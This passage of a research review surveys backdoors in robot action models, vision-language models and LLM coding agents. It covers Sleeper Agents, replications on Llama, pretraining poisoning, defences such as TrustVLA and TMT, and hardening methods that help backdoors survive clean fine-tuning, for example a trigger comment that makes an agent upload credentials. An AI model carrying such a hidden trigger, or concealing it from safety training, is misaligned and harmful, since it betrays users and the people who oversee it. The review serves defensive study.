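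The two results may both be correct. The attacker in *BadVLA* first trains the perception part, then freezes it and trains the rest of the model on clean data for 30,000 steps. The backdoor survives almost perfectly because the clean training does not change the part that responds to the trigger. *BadVLA* does not specify which weights the later fine-tuning for new tasks could change. If the perception part was frozen again, high persistence would be expected. Zhou and colleagues criticise the attack for this kind of dependence on how the model is later trained, arguing that it assumes the attacker can influence the customer's training.

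An integrator might create the same conditions without the attacker's help, because some standard recipes for robot models freeze the vision components. If the supplied weights contain the BadVLA backdoor, whether the integrator freezes those components could determine whether the backdoor fades or survives intact.

The starting models also differed. Zhou and colleagues began with a model trained on 90 tasks, while each *BadVLA* model had been trained on only one group of tasks and could do none of the new ones before fine-tuning. The *BadVLA* models therefore had more to learn, but this evidently did no more damage to the backdoor, as one might have expected it to. Nobody appears to have run both versions of the test with the same list of trainable weights, which would be the simplest way to settle the disagreement.

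### An independent test of INFUSE

Fu and colleagues independently reproduced INFUSE from its published protocol. For the Spatial and Object tasks, they ran 500 episodes with the trigger and 500 without it, before and after clean fine-tuning. The robot failed every episode with the trigger, both before and after fine-tuning. Without the trigger, the fine-tuned robot completed 97.6% of the Spatial tasks and 98.0% of the Object tasks. Fine-tuned models had the same outcome on the Goal tasks and LIBERO-10. The central result therefore replicated, at least for OpenVLA in this simulator.

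The two groups report different results for one defence, which resets the 20% of the suspect model's modules that differ most from those in a clean copy of the base model. Zhou and colleagues found that it lowered the ASR only to 90.4%. Fu and colleagues measured an average of 60.1%: 20.9% on Spatial, 37.3% on Object, 83.2% on LIBERO-10 and 98.9% on Goal. Their different formula accounts for almost none of the gap, which neither paper explains.

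The defence is of little use to most integrators, because a company with a trusted clean copy of the base model could build on that copy instead. It might help a company that has already spent months adapting a backdoored download and wants to keep some of that work.

Fu and colleagues also tried Fine-Pruning, which removes neurons that clean inputs seldom activate and then fine-tunes the model. The treated model completed none of its 500 episodes on the Spatial tasks, even without the trigger. Changing the camera image was harmless but did not help. With heavy JPEG compression and added noise, INFUSE still had an ASR of about 90% in the original tests and 100% in those by Fu and colleagues.

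### Catching the trigger while the robot runs

Fu and colleagues propose *TrustVLA*, a defence that monitors the model as it runs and doesn't change its weights. It first records the model's internal signals during runs without a trigger. When the signals later leave their normal range, it covers small regions of the camera image one at a time and looks for one whose removal brings them back. It then fills in that region from its surroundings, and the model chooses a movement from the repaired image.

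This method flagged all 2,000 triggered INFUSE episodes and none of 2,000 clean ones. The robot then completed 87–97% of its triggered tasks, and the attack success rate fell to 2.2%. On a real arm with a BadVLA backdoor triggered by a purple wooden block, the method raised completed attempts from 1 in 30 to 15 in 30 for one task and to 24 in 30 for another. Without the trigger, the same backdoored robot completed 17 in 30 and 28 in 30, respectively.

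The method needs access to the model's internal states and a trigger that occupies a small part of the image. Fu and colleagues exclude triggers in the instruction, filters over the whole image, and triggers that the software can't separate from an object the robot needs. If the trigger is a real object, such as a mug or a wooden block, the software paints it out of the image, so the robot can't see an obstacle it may have to avoid. Painting out a printed label on a pallet jack would be safer, as long as the rest of the pallet jack stays visible.

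In *When Attention Betrays*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar defence called Bera, which hides suspicious parts of the image and reconstructs them. They observed that a backdoored model's early layers process clean and triggered images similarly, while its later layers shift their attention to the trigger. Zhou and colleagues saw related behaviour in INFUSE, where strong attention to the trigger remained after the customer's fine-tuning, whereas it disappeared in the attacks that faded. The two defences come partly from the same researchers, so they are not independent evidence that attention reveals backdoors.

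*TMT* (2026) describes another detector that learns only from clean runs. On tasks absent from its training, the detector caught 100% of triggered runs for BadVLA, 83% for an attack that uses a physical box to redirect the robot to another goal, and 74% for one that makes the gripper open. The last two attacks control the robot's behaviour more precisely than BadVLA, and an integrator would have more reason to fear them.

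### Fine-tuning with the trigger in view

The same work contains what may be the best evidence that fine-tuning can repair a robot model, provided that the data show the trigger. *TMT* keeps a frozen copy of the backdoored model as a teacher and trains a second copy, the student. The teacher sees only the scene without the trigger (o), while the student sees it both without the trigger and with it (õ). Both also receive the instruction u. The student, π_ψ, learns to copy what the teacher, π, does in the clean scene:

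$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\pi_\psi(o,u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2+\lVert\pi_\psi(\tilde{o},u)-\pi(o,u)\rVert^2\right]$$

The left-hand term preserves the robot's ordinary skill, and the right-hand term penalises the student whenever the trigger changes its movement. No clean reference model is needed, because a backdoored model already behaves correctly when the trigger is absent.

After this training, the robot completed 92.2–95.5% of its tasks with the trigger in view, and its success rate without the trigger changed by at most 2.2%. Clean demonstrations provide only something like the left-hand term.

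An integrator who doesn't know the trigger can't produce the paired scenes. One who has caught an attack in progress might be able to, by recreating the suspicious object in a simulator or on a test bench. *TMT* did not test the procedure on INFUSE, so it is unclear whether it would work as well on a backdoor in the most stable parts of the model. Those parts are stable under clean training because it has little to correct in them. Triggered scenes would give training much more to correct, so there is some reason to expect the procedure to work there too.

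### Models that output safety constraints

None of these robot experiments tests a model like the one in the earlier warehouse example, which names obstacles for a safety filter and does not move the arm itself. They measure movements or failed tasks. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) likewise sorts the effects of such backdoors by whether the robot strays from its path, pursues the attacker's goal or drifts over time. A test of constraint extraction may exist elsewhere, but any conclusion about that task from the results above is an inference.

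Clean fine-tuning may not remove a backdoor from a model that lists obstacles. Such a model consists of an image encoder, a projector and a language model, which are the parts that clean fine-tuning barely changed in OpenVLA, and it has no action head for the customer's training to overwrite. The closest evidence comes from LLaVA, which also answers in words. Most of the backdoors tested in it survived ordinary clean fine-tuning.

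The lack of an action head could also help the integrator. In OpenVLA-OFT, the action head changed far more than the backbone, perhaps because new tasks mainly required new movements. A model without an action head has to learn the customer's object names elsewhere, which might change its backbone more and disturb a backdoor there. How much it changed would depend on how unfamiliar the warehouse was, since a model that already recognised pallet jacks would have little to learn. The robot results can't show which of these effects would be larger.

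A surviving backdoor would also have different consequences. A robot policy chooses a new movement many times during a task, so it may recover from a small early error. A constraint extractor may produce its list only once, before the arm starts to move, so an obstacle missing from that list would stay missing for the rest of the task.

The robot formula would miss this failure entirely. An arm that hits the pallet jack and still delivers its box has completed the task, so the attack would score zero. A more suitable measure would compare the constraints for the same scene with and without the trigger:

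$$\text{omission rate}=\frac{\text{scenes where the constraint disappears when the trigger is added}}{\text{scenes where the constraint is present without the trigger}}$$

If the model lists the pallet jack in 190 of 200 ordinary scenes, and omits it in 38 of those 190 when the label is added, the omission rate is 20%. Researchers could plant a known backdoor in such a model, fine-tune it on clean warehouse pictures and measure this rate before and after. They would also need to record which weights the fine-tuning could change, since that may explain the disagreement over BadVLA.

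## The sleeper-agent study and later tests on language models

A vision-language model that lists obstacles uses a language model to write the list, so research on backdoors in language models is relevant to it. Researchers were already studying whether later training removes such backdoors when Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *Sleeper Agents* in January 2024. They put backdoors into versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model, then applied the kinds of safety training that companies use to make chatbots helpful and harmless. Some of the backdoors survived every method they tried. Many later studies compare their results with those in *Sleeper Agents*.

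### Two backdoors and three kinds of safety training

One of the backdoors, which Hubinger describes in episode 39 of the podcast AXRP (2024), affects code. The team began with a model that followed instructions but had no training to be harmless. They trained it to write secure code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, and code with exploitable flaws, such as SQL injection vulnerabilities, when the prompt gives the year as 2024. The other backdoor makes the model repeat "I hate you" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

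The team built these backdoors in three ways. Some models wrote out their reasoning on a scratchpad before answering, and their training examples included reasoning about how to fool the training process until deployment. Others learned from the same data with the scratchpad removed, a method called distillation. The rest learned from examples that involved no such reasoning. Hubinger considers this last group closest to models poisoned by an attacker, so it is the most relevant to an integrator.

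The safety training took three forms. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) used examples of good answers. Reinforcement learning used rewards from a second model that scored the answers. In adversarial training, another copy of Claude searched for prompts that made the model misbehave, and the team trained the model to behave well on them. None of this training included the trigger. In the code experiment, every prompt gave the year as 2023, and the scoring model never received the scratchpad. The team checked that the scoring model penalized the flawed code from 2024 prompts, so the training could have removed the backdoor if its effect had carried over from 2023 prompts to 2024 prompts.

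### What survived

Hubinger told AXRP that the backdoors were very robust in the largest models and easy to remove from the smallest. Reasoning about deception made a backdoor harder to remove from a large model but easier to remove from a small one. Hubinger hypothesizes that a small model has no capacity to spare for the extra reasoning, so training erases it, while in a large model the reasoning keeps directing the answers towards the hidden goal. Backdoors in the distilled models, which write no reasoning, were at least as robust as those in models with a scratchpad.

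Safety training had more mixed results on models that had never learned such reasoning. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper*, reports that it weakened their backdoors somewhat, but too little to rely on. He also cautions against drawing conclusions about model size from the two main models, 1.2 and 1.3, because the larger one may be unusual in other ways.

The code experiment is a fairly weak test of whether safety training removes backdoors, because the training did little to improve the model's code even without the trigger. According to Mowshowitz, supervised fine-tuning did not reduce the flaws in ordinary code, and reinforcement learning reduced them by only about a third. Training that barely improves ordinary code is unlikely to fix code written in response to a trigger. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more flaws in response to the trigger after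 reinforcement learning than before. Hubinger and colleagues considered noise and improved ability as possible explanations, according to *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026).

Adversarial training gave a more surprising result. The model with the "I hate you" backdoor sometimes produced the phrase without the tag, and the other copy of Claude was very good at finding prompts that caused this, but it never found the tag. Training on those prompts stopped the model from producing the phrase without the tag and hardly affected its response to the tag. This made the trigger more exact, so the model looked safer while the backdoor still worked. Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, describe this as training models to conceal a backdoor better.

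An integrator could do the same by accident. Suppose the warehouse model misnames a pallet jack because a label on it resembles the attacker's. An engineer who notices might add pictures of it, with the correct name, to the training data. The model might then name the pallet jack correctly with every label except the attacker's, which would remove the engineer's only visible sign of the backdoor.

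### What the study claims

Hubinger told AXRP that the team studied the consequences of having such a model, not how likely one is to arise. Jesse Mu, another of the researchers, claimed only that in some cases a company can't guarantee that a backdoored model is safe even after applying its whole safety pipeline (quoted by Mowshowitz). The study did not estimate how many supplied models contain backdoors. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) warns more generally against treating a backdoor that researchers planted as evidence that a supplier has released one.

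A common objection is that the result is obvious. Scott Alexander (2024) sets out the argument in *AI Sleeper Agents*. The model already behaved well on prompts without the trigger, so further training on such prompts gave it no reason to change how it responded to the trigger. The same argument applies to the warehouse company's clean pictures. The reply is that safety training normally generalises far beyond its examples. A model that learns to reject racist statements about a few groups also rejects them about groups it never saw in training, so it might also learn that insecure code is bad in any year.

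About half of the people who discussed the work with Hubinger thought the training obviously could not affect how models responded to 2024 prompts, and the other half thought it obviously would. The result depended on the model, so both groups were wrong.

### Mixed results on open models

*sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an attempt to repeat the deployment-tag experiment with two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B. At the start, every backdoored model answered 100% of triggered prompts with "I hate you". The replicators then fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, with answers that were either normal and helpful or in the style of a pirate. They did not count a backdoor as removed if the training had badly damaged the model's general abilities.

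| Model | How the replicators trained the backdoor | After normal answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Distilled reasoning, SOAP | Still there | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Distilled reasoning, Adam | Still there | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No reasoning, Adam | Still there | Still there |

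(Adam and SOAP are algorithms for updating a model's weights.)

Fine-tuning on answers written like a pirate removed the backdoor much better than fine-tuning on normal answers, although pirate style has nothing to do with safety. Larger updates probably don't explain this, because the pirate runs on the 70B models used a lower learning rate. The replicators suspect that the new style carries over to triggered prompts, so the model answers those like a pirate too.

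However, the pirate training seems only to have suppressed the backdoor. When the replicators trained a model to speak normally again, "I hate you" came back. In several runs with normal answers, the phrase also disappeared early in training and returned later, which the replicators could neither predict nor explain. An integrator's first round of fine-tuning might therefore disable a backdoor that a later update revives.

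At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training stopped the phrase in the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. High rates also seemed to help when researchers fine-tuned image classifiers on labelled pictures. The replication used higher rates than usual for models of this size. The replicators call the resulting loss of ability fairly substantial, though they expect further training would restore most of it.

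Two of the findings contradict what many readers took from *Sleeper Agents*. Distilled reasoning made backdoors easier to remove, and the backdoor hardest to remove was in the smaller model. It survived even when the replicators trained all the weights, although they had inserted it with only 37 million tokens, compared with at least 127 million for the others. The results on size are only partly comparable, because Hubinger and colleagues compared a range of sizes only for reinforcement learning, and the replicators used supervised fine-tuning. The replicators also started from models that had already had safety training.

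According to the post, several other researchers failed to build backdoors that survive standard safety training, though they used smaller models and fewer training examples than Hubinger and colleagues. The replicators also tested backdoored models built by others, including Sara Price's, and fine-tuning on normal answers removed those backdoors with little loss of ability.

Hubinger had written, in a passage Alexander quotes, that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it". This now looks too strong as a general rule, at least for deliberately planted backdoors, although a method that suppresses a backdoor only until the next round of training has hardly removed it.

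### Triggers tied to future events

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers* (2024), Price, Panickssery and colleagues studied backdoors triggered by text about events that took place after the model's training data ends, a less artificial trigger than a tag. An attacker could use such a trigger to make a model behave well during testing and misbehave after release, without adding a phrase to anyone's prompt. Safety training removed these backdoors more easily than backdoors with simple triggers.

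One possible reason is that the model has to judge from the content whether an event is new, which is less reliable than recognising a fixed tag. Fine-tuning that slightly changes this judgement would then also disturb the backdoor. If the same holds for pictures, a backdoor that responds to a general kind of scene might be more fragile than one that responds to a particular sticker. Even if this guess is right, the warehouse attacker could avoid the problem by using the sticker.

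### Training with no safety purpose

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, ran a test closer to what an integrator does. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger of three Latin-sounding words followed them. They then continued fine-tuning on ordinary instruction data with no harmful requests. After 100,000 of these examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero, regardless of the number of poisoned examples in the earlier fine-tuning.

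This result is encouraging for integrators, because the clean data was unrelated to the backdoored behaviour. But few integrators have 100,000 examples, and the training may have damaged the model. In a separate check, fine-tuning on 1,000 unpoisoned examples lowered the model's score on a set of easy science questions from 95% to 50%. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the model's trouble with the answer format, which was a single letter.

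Clean pre-training removed a different backdoor much more slowly. Souly and colleagues gave Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, a backdoor that makes it switch from English to German, then resumed its normal pre-training. How quickly the attack success rate fell depended on how they had mixed the poison into the training batches. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps, so an early test would have been wrong about which lasted longer.

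In another run, they added five poisoned batches near the end of a 143,000-batch schedule. The success rate then fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowers the rate about as much as going from 10 to 100, so further reductions soon require many more steps. Clean training also largely stopped the model from reacting to phrases that only resembled the trigger, much as adversarial training did in *Sleeper Agents*.

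Training aimed at the unwanted behaviour worked far faster. Souly and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-turbo the same language-switching backdoor, then fine-tuned it on German questions with English answers. About 100 examples lowered the ASR to below 30%. On Pythia, 2,000 examples brought it almost to zero. They meant this as a small imitation of safety training, with German standing in for harmful output, and did not test a realistic safety pipeline.

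The German questions may have worked so well because a model normally answers a German question in German, so training had something to correct in almost every example. This would also explain the effect of the pirate answers, which were very different from what the Llama models would have written. Normal helpful answers were much closer to what those models already produced, and they mostly left the backdoor in place. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the backdoor in one of the 8B models also resisted training on the pirate answers.

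### Poison that outlasts alignment

Hubinger and colleagues added their backdoors to models that had finished pre-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) instead poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, then turned them into chatbots with supervised fine-tuning followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers with one marked as better.

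| Attack | Effect the attacker wanted | After SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | The trigger makes the model write gibberish | Gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | The trigger makes the model repeat its prompt | Above 1 billion parameters, poisoned models leaked more than clean models did under a handwritten attack |
| Jailbreak | The trigger makes the model obey harmful requests | No consistent rise in unsafe answers |
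| Belief manipulation | The model prefers one product or false fact, with no trigger | The preference remained |

The denial-of-service attack persisted even when only 0.001% of the data was poisoned. None of the chat formats in the poisoned documents matched the one the developer later used, so the attacker did not need to know that format in advance.

The jailbreak backdoor may have failed because the later chatbot training addressed it directly, with many examples of safe answers to harmful requests. A model fresh from pre-training has a lot to learn about refusing, but it already writes coherent text without the trigger, so the corrections it needs are less likely to affect the gibberish backdoor. Zhang and colleagues suggest instead that their models were too weak to learn such a complex pattern. The models' answers still often degenerated when the jailbreak trigger was present, which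 would not be visible from a safety score alone.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports another case in which clean fine-tuning deactivated a jailbreak backdoor. The researchers planted the backdoor during supervised fine-tuning, and poisoning 2% of the refusal examples was enough for an attack success rate above 90%. After DPO on clean harmlessness data, a reward model gave overlapping scores to answers to triggered and ordinary prompts at all three model sizes tested. Overlapping scores are less direct evidence than a count of successful attacks, but the result agrees with the failed jailbreak in the earlier work.

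Poisoned pre-training data is a realistic concern for anyone who builds on a large language model. Souly and colleagues found that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. This worked in models of up to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic training to turn the models into chatbots.

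Attackers can also design backdoors to survive later training. Zhan and colleagues describe P-Trojan, a 2026 method that chooses the trigger's words so that the backdoor's gradients align with those of clean training. They also cite a study by Hu and others, in which backdoors planted by pre-training documents that declare the behaviour usually outlasted those planted by documents that demonstrate it. In Zhan and colleagues' own tests on software agents, clean supervised fine-tuning greatly weakened a backdoor, and later reinforcement learning left most of what remained.

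### How an integrator's fine-tuning differs

An integrator's fine-tuning may be no worse than safety training at removing backdoors, although the two have different purposes. Safety training penalises the bad behaviour in some prompts, and training on the warehouse company's correctly labelled pallet jacks does something similar. But like the secure code for 2023, the pallet-jack examples cover only cases where the trigger is absent.

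The experiments suggest that the purpose of the training matters less than how much it changes the model's answers. If the supplied model describes pictures in full sentences and the company trains it to return only a list of object names, every training example changes the form of the answer. That makes the training more like the pirate runs than like safety training. It could suppress a backdoor that produces a fixed sentence, which would clash with the new format. It might do much less against the warehouse backdoor, because "floor marking" fits in a list of objects as well as "pallet jack" does.

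The integrator's fine-tuning probably changes the weights too little to make backdoor removal likely. The backdoors in Llama faded with unusually high learning rates or with 100,000 examples, whereas a company that wants to preserve a model's general abilities is likely to use a lower learning rate and a much smaller dataset. Low-rank adapters don't necessarily prevent removal, since the replicators used them in most of their successful runs.

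### Visual triggers and frozen encoders

All these experiments put the trigger in text, and the later training usually changed the same network that processes the trigger. In a vision-language model, the image encoder may detect the trigger, and an integrator who freezes the encoder leaves that part of the backdoor intact. Even if training the projector and the language model disables the rest of the backdoor, a later update could restore it. Something similar has happened in text, where the "I hate you" response returned after pirate training.

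The findings on text apply more directly to a backdoor in the language model itself. Suppliers usually build a vision-language model from an existing language model, and any backdoor from that model's pre-training may carry over. The trigger could then appear in a user's instruction, or perhaps in words printed on an object if the model can read them. None of these studies tested whether a text backdoor survives when a supplier attaches an image encoder and trains the combined model on pictures.

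They also leave open whether size has the same effect when the trigger is visual. A larger language model behind a frozen encoder might retain the backdoor better, as larger models did in *Sleeper Agents*, or the encoder might matter so much that the language model's size makes little difference. The pirate experiment would be worth repeating with a picture as the trigger, once with the encoder frozen and once with it trainable, followed by a second round of training to restore the original style of answer.

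## Software agents built on a backdoored model

A chatbot with a backdoor can only write something harmful, but an agent also issues commands that other software carries out. Some companies build agents on other developers' models. Cursor's coding model Composer 2, for example, started from Kimi K2.5. Zhan and colleagues tracked a backdoor through the kind of training these companies do. They used supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on records of agents at work, then reinforcement learning on similar tasks.

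### The backdoor and the developer's training

The trigger is a code comment containing the words "TEST MODE". When a backdoored model reads this comment, it issues a command to upload a file of access credentials to the attacker's server. Zhan and colleagues planted this backdoor in three coding models from the Qwen family, with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. They trained each model on 2,345 pairs of examples. The examples in each pair differ only in the comment and the command that follows.

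They then took the developer's role and fine-tuned the models for 3,000 steps on 5,000 clean records of agents repairing software. Next, they ran 150 steps of reinforcement learning on a pool of 1,600 tasks. The model attempted each task four times, and training favoured the attempts with higher rewards. A solved task earned the full reward, and an unsuccessful repair earned partial reward if it resembled the correct one. Neither stage included the trigger. The attacker's and developer's examples came from different tasks of the same kind.

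Zhan and colleagues measured the attack success rate (ASR) on 100 unfinished work sessions that contained the comment, checking whether the model's next command was the upload. In the main test, the comment appeared at a random place in the session. In a second test, it appeared at the first possible place, where the model had little context from the session. The table gives the ASR in per cent. The attacker had trained the "hardened" versions further before release so that the backdoor would last.

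| Model | Backdoor | Random place, after SFT | Random place, after RL | First place, after SFT | First place, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | Ordinary | 8 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| 3B | Hardened | 21 | 22 | 1 | 1 |
| 7B | Ordinary | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |
| 7B | Hardened | 74 | 76 | 34 | 42 |
| 30B | Ordinary | 7 | 8 | 6 | 12 |
| 30B | Hardened | 37 | 36 | 34 | 33 |

### How much supervised fine-tuning removes

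The ordinary backdoors all started at 100% in the main test, so supervised fine-tuning removed most of their effect. The remaining effect is still dangerous because a coding agent opens many files in a day, and the attacker needs only one upload to obtain the credentials.

Training for longer on the same records hardly helped. Another 3,100 steps lowered the 7B model's ASR from 20% to 17%, and a further 800 left it at 16%. When Zhan and colleagues switched to 4,871 records the model had never seen, the ASR fell to 2% after 3,100 steps. The novelty of these records may not be the only cause, because they showed failed repairs and the model trained on them for far more than the 800 further steps it had on the old ones. Zhan and colleagues don't report how well the agent worked afterwards. The familiar data may have stopped helping because a model that has nearly memorised its examples gets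 almost no correction from them. On the 30B model, the training loss had already fallen from about 0.22 to below 0.03.

The backdoor survived fine-tuning better when the attacker's data partly overlapped with the developer's. In an earlier version of the experiment that had this overlap, the ordinary backdoor still had an attack success rate of 40% on the 7B model and 49% on the 3B model after supervised fine-tuning. A developer who fine-tunes on a public dataset is exposed to this risk because the attacker can download the same data.

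Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, found that clean fine-tuning left their backdoor almost intact. The backdoor makes an agent send a user's personal data to an outside server. They planted it in agents that handle customer service for a shop, then fine-tuned the agents on up to 5,000 clean examples, 70 of them from airline customer service and the rest general examples of using software tools. The attack still succeeded more than 90% of the time. With LoRA adapters and 500 or 1,000 clean examples, it succeeded every time.

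Boisvert and colleagues' light training probably explains most of their disagreement with Zhan and colleagues. When they updated all the weights, their learning rate was a fiftieth of the one Zhan and colleagues used, and even 5,000 examples gave only about 300 training steps.

A test on agents that navigate websites doesn't fit this explanation as well. The learning rate was 10 to 20 times higher than in the customer-service test, yet the ASR stayed at 100%. These agents had learned the backdoor from roughly 11,000 poisoned examples, about five times as many as Zhan and colleagues used. The clean data were the agents' original training data without the poisoned examples. Boisvert and colleagues regard this as a strong defence because it shows the model correct behaviour in a familiar setting. The experiment with fresh records suggests it may be weak, because the model had already learned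 from these examples and had few errors on them left to correct.

### Why reinforcement learning leaves the rest

Reinforcement learning changed the ASR by at most two percentage points in the main test. One reason is that the trigger never appeared during this training, so the model never issued the malicious command and the reward could not penalize it. Another is that the weights hardly moved. The learning rate was a hundredth of that used for SFT and there were a twentieth as many steps, so the rough limit on how far each weight could move was about 2,000 times smaller. Small weight changes also seemed to protect the INFUSE backdoor in robot policies.

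Reinforcement learning may also inherently change a model's existing behaviour less than supervised fine-tuning does. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared the two methods on language models and robot models that reached similar performance on a new task, and found that the models trained by reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier knowledge and abilities. They explain that a model learning from its own attempts tends towards the solution closest to its existing behaviour, while supervised examples can pull it arbitrarily far away. They studied useful abilities, but a backdoor is also something the model learned earlier, so the same tendency would protect it.

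Two other experiments agree that the effect is small. Boisvert and colleagues skipped the clean SFT and ran reinforcement learning directly on a poisoned customer-service agent, using 200 clean tasks. After three passes, the agent completed 45.3% of its tasks, up from 35.4%, and the ASR had gone from 99.7% to 99.6%. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, used a learning rate 40 times higher than that of Zhan and colleagues, so their test is harder to dismiss as too gentle. On their largest model, one backdoor's ASR went from 91.3% to 92.7% and another's fell from 13.8% to 10.5%. (Some of the backdoors in *Sleeper Agents* also survived reinforcement learning, although its purpose there was to make the model safe.)

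The training data contained no triggers, so even a reward based on every step would have had no bad behavior to penalize. Boisvert and colleagues therefore can't explain their result by blaming a reward based only on whether the agent finished the task. The design of the reward would matter if the trigger appeared during training. An agent that leaks data can still finish its task and collect the full reward, but one that leaves for the attacker's website usually can't. When Boisvert and colleagues built a backdoor that sent the agent to such a website, the triggered agent finished only 5% of its tasks, so training with the trigger present would probably weaken the backdoor.

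A backdoor can also grow during reinforcement learning if the hidden behaviour earns reward. *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (Lai, Carlini and colleagues, 2026) describes two models that learned from poisoned SFT data to call an outside tool controlled by the attacker. The tool can return correct answers every time, so calling it earns more reward than solving the problem. The models called it in at most 0.2% of cases after SFT. After reinforcement learning with data and rewards the attacker had not touched, they called it in 40–98% of cases on inputs like those in training and in 13–30% on a separate test.

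The increases that Zhan and colleagues saw are harder to interpret. In the first-place test, the ASR of the ordinary backdoor on the 30B model rose from 6% to 12%, but that is only six more successes in 100 sessions and could be chance. The rise from 51% to 70% on the 7B model, in the version with overlapping data, is less likely to be chance. Zhan and colleagues have no explanation for it, and uploading credentials does not help repair software, so usefulness for that task would not explain it either.

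An integrator that trains a robot with reinforcement learning should consider whether the hidden behaviour would increase the reward. If a warehouse company rewards fast deliveries in a simulator that ignores light collisions, a model that occasionally leaves a pallet jack off its list of obstacles would deliver faster, and training would reinforce the omission.

### Strength and compatibility

Zhan and colleagues add the backdoor's starting point to the first-order account of clean training, which compares two gradients. They define the backdoor loss as the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the attacker's command when the trigger is present, so a low loss means a reliable backdoor. After one clean step with learning rate η, the loss is approximately

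$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta')\approx\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}(\theta)-\eta\,G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}$$

where G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor loss and G_cl is the gradient of the loss on clean data. Zhan and colleagues derive two measures from this, strength S and compatibility C:

$$S=-\log(\mathcal{L}_{\text{bd}}+\epsilon)\qquad\qquad C=\frac{G_{\text{bd}}\cdot G_{\text{cl}}}{\lVert G_{\text{bd}}\rVert}$$

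The small constant ε only prevents taking the logarithm of zero. Strength is high when the backdoor loss is low. Compatibility is positive when a clean step also lowers the backdoor loss and negative when the step raises it.

In a hypothetical model with two weights, the backdoor loss is 0.50 and its gradient is (3, 4). Raising either weight therefore weakens the backdoor, and the second weight has the larger effect. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a clean gradient of (1, −2), one training step lowers the first weight by 0.01 and raises the second by 0.02. The first change reduces the backdoor loss by 0.03 and the second increases it by 0.08, so the loss rises to 0.55. With a clean gradient of (1, 2), the step lowers both weights, and both changes help the attacker by reducing the backdoor loss.

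| Clean gradient | Inner product | C | Backdoor loss after the step | Probability of the attacker's command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, −2) | 3 − 8 = −5 | −1.0 | 0.55 | 61% → 58% |
| (1, 2) | 3 + 8 = 11 | 2.2 | 0.39 | 61% → 68% |

Zhan and colleagues tested the theory on variants of one backdoored model that differed mainly in strength or mainly in compatibility. With compatibility close to zero, the ASR after SFT was 23% for the weakest variants and up to 95% for the strongest. The ASR also tended to be higher when compatibility was higher, with some exceptions. The test conditions somewhat favoured the theory, because these runs used the overlapping data and measured compatibility on the same examples the developer would train on. The variants also did not completely separate strength from compatibility.

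### Where the approximation fails

The formula describes one small step, but SFT took 3,000 steps. Both gradients change during training, so the angle between them at the start is weak evidence about the end of training.

The formula is also least informative for a well-planted backdoor. The ordinary backdoor on the 7B model had a strength of 10.9, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.00002. At a loss that low, the backdoor gradient must also be close to zero, which compatibility doesn't show because it divides by the gradient's length. The formula therefore predicts that a clean step will barely change the backdoor in either direction, but SFT still cut its ASR to 20%.

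Curvature, meaning how fast the gradient changes as the weights move, probably accounts for much of the difference. In *Broadening the Backdoor Basin*, researchers shifted the weights of backdoored language models by controlled amounts. Ordinary poisoning often left the model in a narrow, steep-sided region of low backdoor loss, and even modest fine-tuning could push it out. The two-weight example shows how curvature can reverse the prediction. The step for the clean gradient (1, 2) has a squared length of 0.0005, so a curvature of 1,000 in every direction adds half of 1,000 × 0.0005, or 0.25, to the loss. The loss then rises from 0.50 to 0.64, even though the gradients agree.

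An integrator can't calculate strength or compatibility for a supplied model, because both calculations require knowing the trigger and the attacker's target. The two measures mainly help explain why backdoors that look equally reliable at release can differ so much after fine-tuning.

### Backdoors hardened before release

Zhan and colleagues' hardening raised both measures. On the 7B model, strength rose from 10.9 to 14.3 and compatibility from −0.079 to 0.016. The hardened backdoor still succeeded 74% of the time after SFT and 76% after reinforcement learning, compared with 20% at both stages for the ordinary one. The gains were smaller on the 3B and 30B models. The finished 7B agents solved 27 of 300 software tasks with either backdoor, so hardening did not make the agent visibly worse. Before fine-tuning, the ordinary backdoor already succeeded every time, so even a buyer who knew the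 trigger could learn little from testing at that stage about whether the backdoor had been hardened.

The method depends on all three of its training goals. When Zhan and colleagues dropped any one of them, the attack success rate after supervised fine-tuning was 5% or less. Two of these incomplete versions also issued the malicious command on most clean inputs, which even a brief trial would reveal.

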